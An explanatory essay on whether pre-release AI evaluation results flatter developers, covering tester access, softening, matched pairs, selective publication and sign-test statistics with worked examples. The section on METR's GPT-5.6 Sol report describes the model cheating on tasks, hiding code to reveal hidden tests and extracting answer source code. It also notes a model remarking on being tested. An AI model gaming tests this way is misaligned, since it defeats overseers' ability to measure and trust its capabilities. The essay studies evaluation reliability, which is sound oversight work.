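# Whether pre-release test results on AI models lean in the developer's favour

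## What would it mean for pre-release results to lean one way?

Companies that build large AI models test them before release and publish some of the results. Some tests measure useful skills, such as mathematics or programming. Others look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon, and for misbehaviour, such as deceiving users. Outside organisations also run tests, some before release and many more after it.

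A pre-release result is a finding that the developer or an outside tester with early access obtained about a model before the public could use it. A post-release result is a finding about the same model from after that point. If pre-release results regularly made models look better than post-release results do, anyone who acts on a release-day report would want to know that and why, though the reason would be harder to establish than the pattern.

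### Who tests, and when

Three groups test a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) before release. The developer's own staff test it. The developer may also invite or pay outside evaluators, such as METR, which measures what models can do on their own, or Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people overseeing them. Government bodies also test it, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to the trade news outlet MeriTalk, and signed further ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

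In most of this outside testing, the tester sends the model tasks through an API, an interface for other people's software, and records its responses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the typical arrangement, with the tester working on a checkpoint, one saved version of a model. Training produces many checkpoints, and the version that testers see early may differ from the one that the developer releases. Testers also usually have little time. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

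After release, anyone who can get an account can test the model, including university groups, security companies and benchmark makers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed current practice and found that only a select few evaluators receive early or privileged access. An unaffiliated tester is one who has no access agreement with the developer and takes no payment from it.

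A tester that assesses a model after release can still be affiliated with the developer. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that CAISI's May 2026 agreements cover assessment both before and after release. An institute that wants early access to the next model has the same reasons to be tactful whether it tests before or after release.

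### Why early testers depend on the developer

An access-dependent tester is an outside tester who needs the developer's permission to test models before release. Developers mostly give that permission voluntarily. Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that companies largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, how people interpret the results and what becomes public. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that requires large developers to undergo yearly outside audits, but only from 2028.

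Events in the autumn of 2026 suggest how quickly access can stop. Anthropic reportedly left the UK institute out of pre-release testing of its Mythos 5.1 model, the first such omission for an Anthropic model (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Later in September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until American officials had checked them. In October, the British government announced that its institute would keep its early access. On whether that would last, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The White House request came from a government that wanted to check the models first, not from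 a developer unhappy with a harsh report. It is therefore evidence that the institute depends on others for access, but not that anyone softened their findings.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work by Meredith Whittaker to describe an implicit pressure that may affect researchers who rely on a company's infrastructure. They have reason to avoid findings that could put their future access at risk, even if nobody censors them.

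Nobody can tell from the incentives alone how strong this pressure is. Evaluators also depend on a reputation for candour. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories demanded that evaluators keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Some incentives may even favour reporting danger. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts the independence of many evaluator organisations because they share people with the AI industry and grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in catastrophic risk from AI. But funders who worry about catastrophe might make an evaluator more willing to report danger. Since the incentives point both ways, it seems better to look at the results.

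### What counts as softening

Softening is any shading of a finding in the developer's favour. It doesn't require lying, and it may not require intent. Kalkar and colleagues point out that bias can unconsciously affect what experts notice, which evidence they pursue and how they present it. Softening can occur at five places.

1. The choice of tests. A tester with ten hacking tests to hand, and time for six, runs the six that the model will probably fail.
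2. The effort. The tester stops once a reassuring score comes in, although another few days of attempts might have changed it. (A tester who stops because the access has run out has softened nothing.)
3. The analysis. Suppose a model succeeds in 30 of 100 hacking attempts, and 20 of the others broke off because of a software fault. If the tester counts those 20 as failures, the score is 30%. If the tester leaves them out, it is 37.5%. Either choice is defensible, and one of them suits the developer.
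4. The wording. "The model completed three of ten intrusions" turns into "the model cannot reliably carry out intrusions". Both sentences are true.
5. The decision to publish. An unwelcome result stays in the drawer, or comes out so late that few people care. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, so this decision is not always the tester's alone.

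A careful reader may notice evasive wording, but other ways of favouring the developer are nearly impossible to detect from outside. Brundage and colleagues likewise complain that one can rarely tell from public information whether developers or testers "softened or withheld" negative findings.

Developers can soften their own results too, and their motive is more direct. Brundage and colleagues mention internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a launch can happen on time. Because developers and outside testers have different motives, a lean in a set of early results that combines their figures might come entirely from one group.

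Unlike softening, honest error goes in both directions. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues write that an evaluator with poor access can miss a dangerous ability that exists or overestimate one. A tester who makes both mistakes about equally often will be wrong about many individual models but roughly right on average. Results lean one way if they are still off in that direction after averaging across many models.

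A lean can have an innocent cause, however. A kitchen scale that nobody has reset to zero can read 20 grams heavy every time without anyone cheating. Similarly, early testers may face a constraint that later testers don't, such as a short deadline, and it may push their results the same way each time.

### Which direction flatters

Whether a test score favours the developer depends on what the test measures. A low score makes a model look better on tests for dangerous abilities or misbehaviour, while a high score does so on ordinary benchmarks. For example, a model that completed only a few tasks on a test of hacking ability would look safe, but on a mathematics benchmark the developer would want a high score to advertise.

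This makes it possible to put very different tests on one footing. The divergence of a pair is the difference between its two results, and it counts as positive when the pre-release result is the more flattering:

- where a low score flatters, divergence = post-release result − pre-release result;
- where a high score flatters, divergence = pre-release result − post-release result.

The table applies the rule to imaginary figures.

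| Measure | Flattering direction | Pre-release | Post-release | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks completed | low | 20% | 35% | +15 points |
| Mathematics problems solved | high | 88% | 80% | +8 points |
| Conversations in which the model deceives the user | low | 6% | 4% | −2 points |

In the first two rows, the early result was more favourable to the developer than the later one, even though the hacking score rose and the mathematics score fell. In the last row, the early result was less favourable.

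Analysts have to use the kind of measure to decide which direction is flattering before anyone looks at the numbers. If they could decide afterwards what the company "really" wanted, they could make almost any divergence positive. For example, a company that sells its model to security teams may be happy with a high hacking score. The signs of the divergences can be compared across rows, but the sizes do not compare well. Fifteen points on a hacking test and two points on a deception rate are on different scales, and the smaller figure could matter more.

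### Why one disagreement proves little

Suppose the hacking row were real, and an access-dependent tester reported 20% while an unaffiliated tester got 35% from the same model two months later. The gap could exist without the first tester having softened its result, because the score depends partly on how the tester runs the test. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Much of this work goes into the scaffold (or harness), the software around a model that gives it tools and runs it step by step. The tester also sets a token budget, the amount of text that the model may read and write in one attempt at a task, and a model that runs out of budget halfway through an intrusion scores a failure. The second tester may have had a better scaffold, a larger budget, a slightly different checkpoint, or luck.

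It helps to write the divergence of any one pair as a sum:

divergence = softening + effect of unequal effort + effect of different versions + chance

The formula is only a way to keep track of the causes, which need not literally add up like this, and nobody observes the terms on the right separately. With a single pair, a large contribution from chance can't be distinguished from a large contribution from softening. Over many pairs, the chance terms mostly cancel because some are positive and some negative, while any effect that pushes the same way each time remains. This requires matched pairs, each consisting of a pre-release and a post-release result on the same model and the same measure, under conditions as alike as possible. The closer the match, the smaller the terms for effort and version.

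A collection of matched pairs can therefore show a lean that a single disagreement between two testers cannot, but it does not show the cause. The lean could be due to softening, unequal effort, different versions of the model, selective publication or chance.

Unequal effort is the most obvious alternative explanation to softening, because later testers can take as long as they like and build on what earlier testers learned.

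Differences between the version tested early and the one released can move the divergence in either direction. If the developer goes on training the model after the early tests, the released version may be better at hacking, which makes the divergence positive. But developers sometimes fix what early testing finds. Brundage and colleagues note that the UK and US government institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release. The early report is then harsher than the later one, and the divergence is negative. The same can happen when early testers get a "helpful-only" variant, which lacks the usual refusals. Charnock, Williams and colleagues list such variants among the things that outside evaluators test. A member of the public who tries the same hacking tasks on the released model may be blocked by its safeguards and record a lower score. So an average divergence near zero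 would not show that early testers hadn't softened their results, because repairs and refusals could offset the softening.

Selective publication has no term in the sum because it changes which pairs are visible. A later tester who repeats an early result and gets the same figure has less reason to publish than one who gets double the figure. If only the second tester publishes, the visible pairs will lean towards positive divergences even if the full set does not. Selective publication can also be softening, by the definition above, if an early tester withholds a bad result to spare the developer. A later tester who never writes up a matching result has not softened, because the omission does the developer no favour.

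When there are only a few pairs, chance could still explain a lean in the results. Four tosses of a fair coin all come up heads one time in sixteen, so four positive divergences out of four would only suggest a lean.

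## Which results can be paired, and which never appear?

A matched pair compares two results for the same model. This matters because early and late testers examine different sets of models, and models can differ from one another far more than testers do.

Suppose early testers run a hacking test on three strong models and get 10%, 30% and 50%, averaging 30%. Later testers get 14%, 35% and 53% from the same three models. They also test two weak models that had no early test, which score 4% and 6%. The five later results average 22.4%, so the early testers look harsher. But for each of the three models both groups tested, the early result was more flattering, with divergences of +4, +5 and +3 points.

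One can write each result roughly as a sum:

- early result = the model's ability + effect of the early tester's conditions + chance
- later result = the model's ability + effect of the later tester's conditions + chance

Subtracting one tester's score from the other's cancels out the model's ability, but only imperfectly at the ends of a scale. If a model already solves every task, better methods can't raise its score in the later test, so the divergence will be close to zero whatever the early tester did.

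### What has to match

Subtracting one score from the other does not correct for differences in test conditions. The most important are differences in the checkpoint, the safeguards, the task set and its version, the scaffold, the token budget, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. On a test of a dangerous ability, where a low score favours the developer, any difference that lowers the early score or raises the later one makes the divergence more positive. On an ordinary benchmark, the same difference makes it more negative.

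Unaffiliated testers usually can't match the checkpoint, since they can only get the version that the developer released. METR (2026) published its summary for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but its observations date from 23 September and concern an early snapshot, which Anthropic may have improved before release. (The dates are also a reason to sort results by when the tester obtained them. An analyst who went by publication could put an early result on the wrong side of the release.)

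A better comparison is possible for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR reported on in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. Only the final checkpoint is a good comparison for the public model, because the public model may refuse some hacking tasks.

The task set can cause larger errors. For Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran a minimal set of 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick idea of the most the model could do. If a model solved 30% of 38 such tasks and 90% of 70 easier ones, an early tester who ran only the hard tasks would report 30%, and a later tester who ran all 108 would report 69%. The divergence would be +39 points, even though the model did equally well on every task both testers used. Comparing only the shared tasks avoids this error, but it requires both testers to publish results task by task.

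Tests also change over time. METR's web page of results on software tasks, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, distinguishes version 1.0 of the test from version 1.1, which has more tasks. Results from different versions are mismatched if paired, and the direction of the error depends on which tasks METR added.

According to the same page, METR tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, picks one of several scaffolds and fixes spurious failures before the main test. An early tester with a poorly suited scaffold will get a lower ability score, so the divergence will tend to be positive. Too small a token budget has the same effect, but only if the model runs out, which METR checks after its runs. Once a model has all the tokens it can use, a larger budget doesn't change its score, so results from two testers with different budgets may still make a fair pair.

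With the number of attempts, the question is what the tester does with them. METR makes six independent runs at each task. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each run, the average over six runs will be about 20%, and more runs will only make that figure steadier. But some testers count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts, each with probability p, is

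1 − (1 − p)^k

which for p = 0.2 and k = 6 is about 74%. If the early tester averages and the later one counts any success, the divergence is +54 points on that task, from identical behaviour by the model.

Hardly any real pair will match on all of these, so requiring a full match would leave almost nothing to count. Mismatches that favour the early tester in some pairs and the later one in others are tolerable because they average out, but a token budget that is smaller before release in every pair does not. It therefore seems better to sort pairs by how closely they match, before looking at how their results diverge, than to pool them all.

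### How far a scoring rule can move a result

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on the scoring rule alone. METR wanted to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half the time. Length here means how long a human expert needs, and has nothing to do with how long the model takes. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, of roughly this form:

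probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. That probability is one half when t equals h. If a model succeeds at nearly all the shorter tasks, h depends largely on a handful of the longest ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated on the same type of scaffold. METR then calculated the time horizon under three scoring rules.

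| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and all three come from the same runs of the same model. Leaving out the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why that interval is so wide. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

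If METR had published only the first figure and a later tester had published only the last, from the same data, the divergence would be more than +258 hours, even though neither had softened its results. The low figure is the flattering one, because a long time horizon suggests that a model could do dangerous things unaided. METR's standard rule gives the most flattering of the three results, but METR already had the rule and published the alternatives next to it, which is about as much as a tester can do to show that it didn't choose an analysis for its result.

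Even under one rule, this would make a weak pair. A later estimate of 30 hours would be nearly three times as high but still within METR's interval. Since May 2026 METR has also warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so even a hundred-hour difference between two results above that level can be little evidence about either tester.

Corrections can also change a figure. In late February 2026, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours. On 3 March, METR fixed a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* later described 11.3 hours as roughly on par with Opus 4.6, so the estimate seems to have fallen by a few hours. An analyst who paired a figure from before the correction with one from after it would record a difference that came from METR's software.

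### One tester or two

The same organisation can test a model before and after release. METR evaluates unreleased models for developers, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evaluations of public models. If the two sets of results include the same model and the same tasks, they can form a same-tester pair, in which the tester's habits, task suite and scoring rule are likely to match.

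Such a pair can show whether a tester's findings change once the model is public. The developer often has less control over the text after release. Writing about GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said it could freely publish anything that depended only on information that had become public. So if a tester reported a higher hacking score after release, with the same checkpoint and the same effort, the terms of early access would be an obvious possible explanation.

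A divergence of zero in a same-tester pair is harder to interpret. According to METR's website, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens (an allowance for running their models), which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. A tester that receives such support could still lose it after a model's release. If it softened both results equally, the softening would cancel out of the divergence, just as the model's ability does.

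A two-tester pair compares an early result from a tester that depends on the developer for access with a later result from an unaffiliated tester. Any softening affects only the early result, so the gap between the two should show it in full. The gap will also include every standing difference between the testers. If the later laboratory always allows twice the token budget, it may get higher scores on all fifty models that the two have in common, and adding more models won't correct for that. Pairs from many different testers would help, as would models that both testers had tested after release. If the unaffiliated tester's scores on those models are usually 6 points higher, a 6-point gap on models that the other tester saw early would not be evidence that early access made a difference.

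It isn't always clear who produced the pre-release result in a pair. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff. METR ran only a few tests of its own. Comparing METR's overall judgement with a later test would therefore check Anthropic's figures as much as METR's.

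Some early findings are also judgements without a number. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. A later tester could agree or disagree, but an analyst could record a divergence only by first turning the conclusion into a yes-or-no question, and the result would depend a good deal on how that question was worded.

### What a developer can change or block

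Developers often get to read an outside tester's early findings before the public does, and sometimes get to alter them. The terms vary, and METR has been unusually open about its own.

METR worked on the GPT-5.6 Sol report under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text. METR wrote in a footnote that it understood the review to be a check for confidential information, and that it had changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result. It also warned there that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so the public should not rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight. We have only METR's word that the review didn't change its conclusions, but a tester anxious to please OpenAI would probably have left the warning out.

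Anthropic's rights went further in one respect for Claude Opus 5.5. METR (2026) drafted a summary of its evaluation, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off on the final text. The summary appeared in the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its test results. The same terms applied to Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. METR could refuse an edit that it thought misleading, but a reader who has only the final text can't tell whether Anthropic made minor edits or changed a conclusion.

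Publishing each version would settle that. METR did something close to this in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work. Anthropic revised the report, so METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions, with an appendix on the process and what changed between them.

In October 2026, Anthropic had the even stronger right to veto an entire review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) stated in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had used neither power, and that they had made minor changes after its feedback but kept all their conclusions.

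Redaction had a much larger effect on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published in November. METR used extensive internal information to examine how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether any finding depended on it. METR shared its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

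Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business and science committee, asked for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access like an employee's and would publish its results, though some of the underlying information would have to stay private. The assessment would not form a matched pair, because it is about the company's research and not a single model, but it suggests a difficulty for future pairs. Greater access should improve a tester's judgement, but outsiders can then compare a smaller share of the evidence with a later test.

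These rights don't show that any developer has suppressed an unwelcome finding, and METR has published several such findings. In its original review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These cases suggest that review rights don't keep out all bad news, but they can't show how much a tester left out because it expected the developer to object.

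When a developer paraphrases an outside tester's findings, it is safer to consult the tester's own report. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and the next day it corrected its account of Eleos AI Research's findings to reflect the latest version of Eleos's report. An analyst who had copied the first account would have recorded an outdated result.

### Pairs that never appear

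A pair needs two published results, and either may be missing. Sometimes there was no early test. The UK institute, for example, reportedly did not test Mythos 5.1 before its release.

Testers sometimes examine a model without giving a verdict. Apollo Research had early access to Claude Opus 4.6 but decided not to provide a formal assessment. According to Anthropic's system card, the model commented so often on being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. That is a respectable scientific reason, but in a dataset of pairs, the gap looks the same as if the tester had withheld a bad result.

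The later result can be missing too. METR's policy is to publish a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. It applies this rule to every model, which protects against publishing only welcome results. But METR has limited capacity and tells readers not to treat its page as a complete record. A copy of the page from August 2026 had no time horizon for some recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

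The condition that METR must be able to stand behind an estimate could also unintentionally skew which results are missing. The hardest models to measure are those that solve nearly all the tasks or cheat on many of them, and an accurate report on them might be unflattering. METR published its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol with a warning, but if it or another tester withheld such estimates, the missing results would mostly be for the most worrying models.

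An invented example shows how withholding results can hide softening. Early testers examine 20 models for hacking ability and get reassuring results on 12 and alarming ones on 8. They publish all 12 reassuring results but only 2 of the alarming ones. Later, unaffiliated testers examine all 20 models, get the same figures and publish everything. Early and later results can be paired for 14 models, and the figures match in every pair. An analyst who looked only at the pairs would find no lean, even though on release day the public had seen only 2 of the early testers' 8 alarming results.

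The clue is in the later results that have no partner. All 6 of them are alarming, against 2 of the 14 that have one. To use that clue, the analyst has to know that early tests of those 6 models took place, which is a good reason for testers to announce every test they begin. (Real tests are noisier than this. Early results that came out high by luck would be more likely to disappear, so withholding would leave a slight positive lean among the pairs that remain.)

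Later testers can create the opposite error. Suppose early testers report honestly on 40 models, and later testers repeat all 40 tests but mainly write up the results that surprise them. If surprises in either direction were equally likely to be published, the visible pairs would exaggerate how much the results disagree but would not lean either way. But a finding that a model is more dangerous than its release-day report suggested may well attract more attention than a finding that it is safer, and the published record might then look like this.

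| Later result, compared with the early one | Tests done | Tests published |
|---|---|---|
| Less flattering | 10 | 9 |
| The same | 20 | 4 |
| More flattering | 10 | 3 |

Positive and negative divergences are equally common in the full set. Among the published pairs, positive ones outnumber negative ones by three to one, even though nobody has softened any results.

An analyst can reduce this error by starting from a list of model releases and looking for the pre-release and later results on each, instead of collecting published disagreements. Later testers are most useful when they commit beforehand to testing every model on the list and publishing every result.

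## How does a sign test detect a lean across many pairs?

The simplest way to look for a lean in a list of matched pairs is to count the positive divergences. If early results are no more flattering than later ones on the whole, positive and negative divergences should be about equally common. The sign test gives the probability of a count at least as lopsided as the observed one if each divergence were equally likely to be positive or negative. The physician John Arbuthnot reasoned this way in 1710 about London's birth records, which showed more boys than girls in each of 82 years.

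Counting signs discards the size of each divergence, but it lets an analyst combine measures on different scales, such as a hacking score and a deception rate. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, notes the same advantage when comparing two machine-learning methods on many unrelated datasets.

### From signs to a probability

Suppose n pairs have a divergence other than zero. If each is equally likely to come out positive or negative, independently of the others, the probability of exactly k positives is

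P(k) = C(n, k) / 2^n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of n. With 10 pairs there are 2^10 = 1,024 equally likely sequences of signs. One of them has 10 positives and ten have 9, so the probability of 9 or more is 11/1,024, or about 1.1%. Early results could also lean against the developer, and 9 or more negatives would be just as surprising. Doubling the figure allows for this and gives about 2.1%.

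The result is the two-sided p-value. If k is the larger of the two counts, then

p = 2 × [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2^n

The p-value is the probability of a count at least this lopsided if there were no lean, not the probability that there is no lean. An even split gives p = 1. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

To reach significance, an analyst needs 6 positives out of 6 (p = 0.031), 9 out of 10 (p = 0.021) or 15 out of 20 (p = 0.041). Five pairs can never be enough, because even 5 out of 5 gives p = 2/32 = 0.0625. (Demšar's table of critical values does list 5 out of 5 as significant, apparently because it uses an approximation that works badly for so few pairs.)

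An analyst who cared only about leans in the developer's favour could skip the doubling, and 5 out of 5 would then pass with p = 0.031. This is legitimate if the analyst decides on it beforehand and would ignore a lean the other way. With AI models, repairs and safeguards could well produce such a lean, so the two-sided test seems safer.

Medical researchers use the same test when the studies they want to combine report too little information for a better method. *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods* (McKenzie and Brennan, 2024), a chapter of a standard handbook for medical reviews, gives the example of an invented review in which 10 of 12 studies favour midwife-led care (p = 0.039). That is 83% of the studies, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 55% to 95%, so a significant sign test can leave the strength of the lean quite unclear.

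Analysts usually drop ties, because a divergence of zero has no sign. Demšar prefers to split them evenly between the two sides, because a tie is evidence that the two things being compared are equal. The choice can matter a good deal. Suppose that of 20 pairs, 9 are positive, 1 is negative and 10 are tied. Dropping the ties leaves 9 positives out of 10 (p = 0.021), while splitting them gives 14 out of 20 (p = 0.115). Dropping ties is reasonable if the question is which way results lean when they differ, but an analyst who does so should report how many there were, since ten ties out of 20 would suggest that early results are often right.

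### How many pairs are enough

A test's power is the probability that it detects a lean of a given strength. Here, a 70% lean means each divergence has a 70% chance of being positive. The table shows how often a sign test would then give a significant result in the right direction.

| Pairs | Positives needed | Power, 60% lean | Power, 70% lean | Power, 80% lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 5% | 12% | 26% |
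| 8 | 8 | 2% | 6% | 17% |
| 10 | 9 | 5% | 15% | 38% |
| 20 | 15 | 13% | 42% | 80% |
| 50 | 33 | 24% | 78% | 99% |
| 200 | 115 | 79% | over 99% | over 99% |

An analyst needs about 50 pairs to detect a 70% lean about four times in five, and about 200 to detect a 60% lean as often. A test with eight pairs is less likely to detect a lean than one with six, because 7 out of 8 just misses significance, so all eight have to be positive. With ten pairs or fewer, a non-significant result is very weak evidence that there is no lean.

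The strength of a lean in this sense depends on noise as well as on how far early results are off. If divergences scatter around their average in the usual bell-shaped way, then

probability of a positive divergence = Φ(average divergence / standard deviation)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and the standard deviation measures the scatter. Suppose early results are 1 point too flattering on average. With a standard deviation of 2 points, 69% of divergences will be positive. With 4 points, only 60% will be, and the analyst will need roughly four times as many pairs to detect the same 1-point lean. The noise in AI tests can be large. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, points out that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. Running each test more times may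 be cheaper than finding another 150 pairs.

In *Misuse of the sign test in narrative synthesis of evidence*, Nikolakopoulos (2020) raises an objection that stems from this dependence on noise. The binomial formula assumes that every pair has the same chance of being positive. This is true if no pair has a lean, because every chance is then one half. But if real effects differ in size, the chances differ from pair to pair, and the test can give misleading results.

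Nikolakopoulos imagines 12 studies. In 7 of them the treatment helps, but so weakly that each study has only a 55% chance of showing a benefit. In the other 5 it does harm, and each study has only a 5% chance of wrongly showing a benefit. Most of the true effects are positive, yet the sign test has a 12.6% chance of finding a significant negative result and less than a 0.1% chance of finding a significant positive one. Nikolakopoulos concedes that his scenarios are extreme, but something similar could happen with AI models. Early results might make most models look slightly too good, and make a few that the developer repaired before release look much too bad.

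The objection doesn't make a significant result more likely when chance alone decides the signs, but it does limit what the result means. A count of 15 out of 20 is evidence that the signs are not all fair coin tosses, but it doesn't show that early results are too favourable for 75% of models. A fair coin is also the wrong benchmark if later testers put in more effort, since positives could then outnumber negatives without any softening.

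### A worked example with eight models

Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of AI models, compared developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond with its own. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with PhDs get 65% of them right, while skilled non-experts get 34% even with access to the web. Larger sets of paired scores exist, but this one is small enough to work through by hand.

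Epoch AI took one model from each of eight developers, choosing the best performer among those it had run the test on. A high score on this test favours the developer, so the divergence is the published score minus the later one.

| Model | Published score (%) | Later score (%) | Divergence (points) | Standard error of later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
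| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch AI tested each of the eight models separately. It divided the model's divergence by the standard error, which measures how far a score is likely to be off by chance, and counted the divergence as significant if the result was above about 1.96 or below about −1.96. The results furthest from zero were 1 for Llama 4 Maverick and −1 for Mistral Large, each with p = 0.32, so none was close to significant. Epoch AI concluded that systematic over-estimation seemed to be rare.

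But separate tests are a poor way to look for a shared lean. With these standard errors, a published score had to be off by roughly 4 to 6 points for the difference to be significant. If all eight developers had published scores 2 points too high, most or all of those errors would have gone undetected. Demšar gives an extreme example in which one method beats another on each of 1,000 datasets, but never by a significant margin. Any one win could be luck, but it is hard to believe that all 1,000 were. For the same reason, McKenzie and Brennan consider it unacceptable to count only the significant results in a review. They cite work showing that the power of that method usually falls towards zero as the number of studies grows.

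Taken together, 6 of the 8 published scores are higher than the later ones, and the average divergence is +0.66 points. The sign test gives

p = 2 × (28 + 8 + 1) / 256 = 0.29

so a count this lopsided would turn up by chance more than a quarter of the time. This is no evidence of a lean, but it isn't good evidence against one either, as eight pairs would reveal a 70% lean only about 6% of the time.

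Some of the signs are also fragile. One question out of 198 is worth about half a point, and the divergences for DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3 and Grok 4 are all smaller than that. Treating these three as ties would leave 4 positives out of 5, and five pairs are too few for a significant result.

#### What happens without Mistral

Mistral had not published a GPQA score for its model, so Epoch AI used a result from a third-party evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. There is a good case for leaving this result out, because a comparison of developers' own scores should probably contain only those. Without it, the count is 6 out of 7, and the sign test gives p = 0.125.

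The effect is larger with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also uses the sizes of the divergences. It suits measures on a common scale, and here every figure is a percentage on the same test. The analyst ranks the divergences by size, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks of the positive and negative divergences separately. If there is no lean and the divergences scatter symmetrically around zero, each rank is equally likely to belong to a positive or a negative divergence.

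Of the eight models, only DeepSeek and Mistral have negative divergences. DeepSeek's is the smallest of the eight (rank 1) and Mistral's is the second largest (rank 7), so the negative ranks add up to 8. In 25 of the 256 ways to assign signs to eight ranks, the negative ranks add up to 8 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 2 × 25/256 = 0.195. Without Mistral, the only negative rank is DeepSeek's 1. Of the 128 possible sign assignments, 2 give a negative total of 1 or less, so p = 2 × 2/128 = 0.031.

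| | Positives | Average divergence | Sign test | Wilcoxon test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Mistral | 6 of 8 | +0.66 | p = 0.29 | p = 0.195 |
| Without Mistral | 6 of 7 | +1.14 | p = 0.125 | p = 0.031 |

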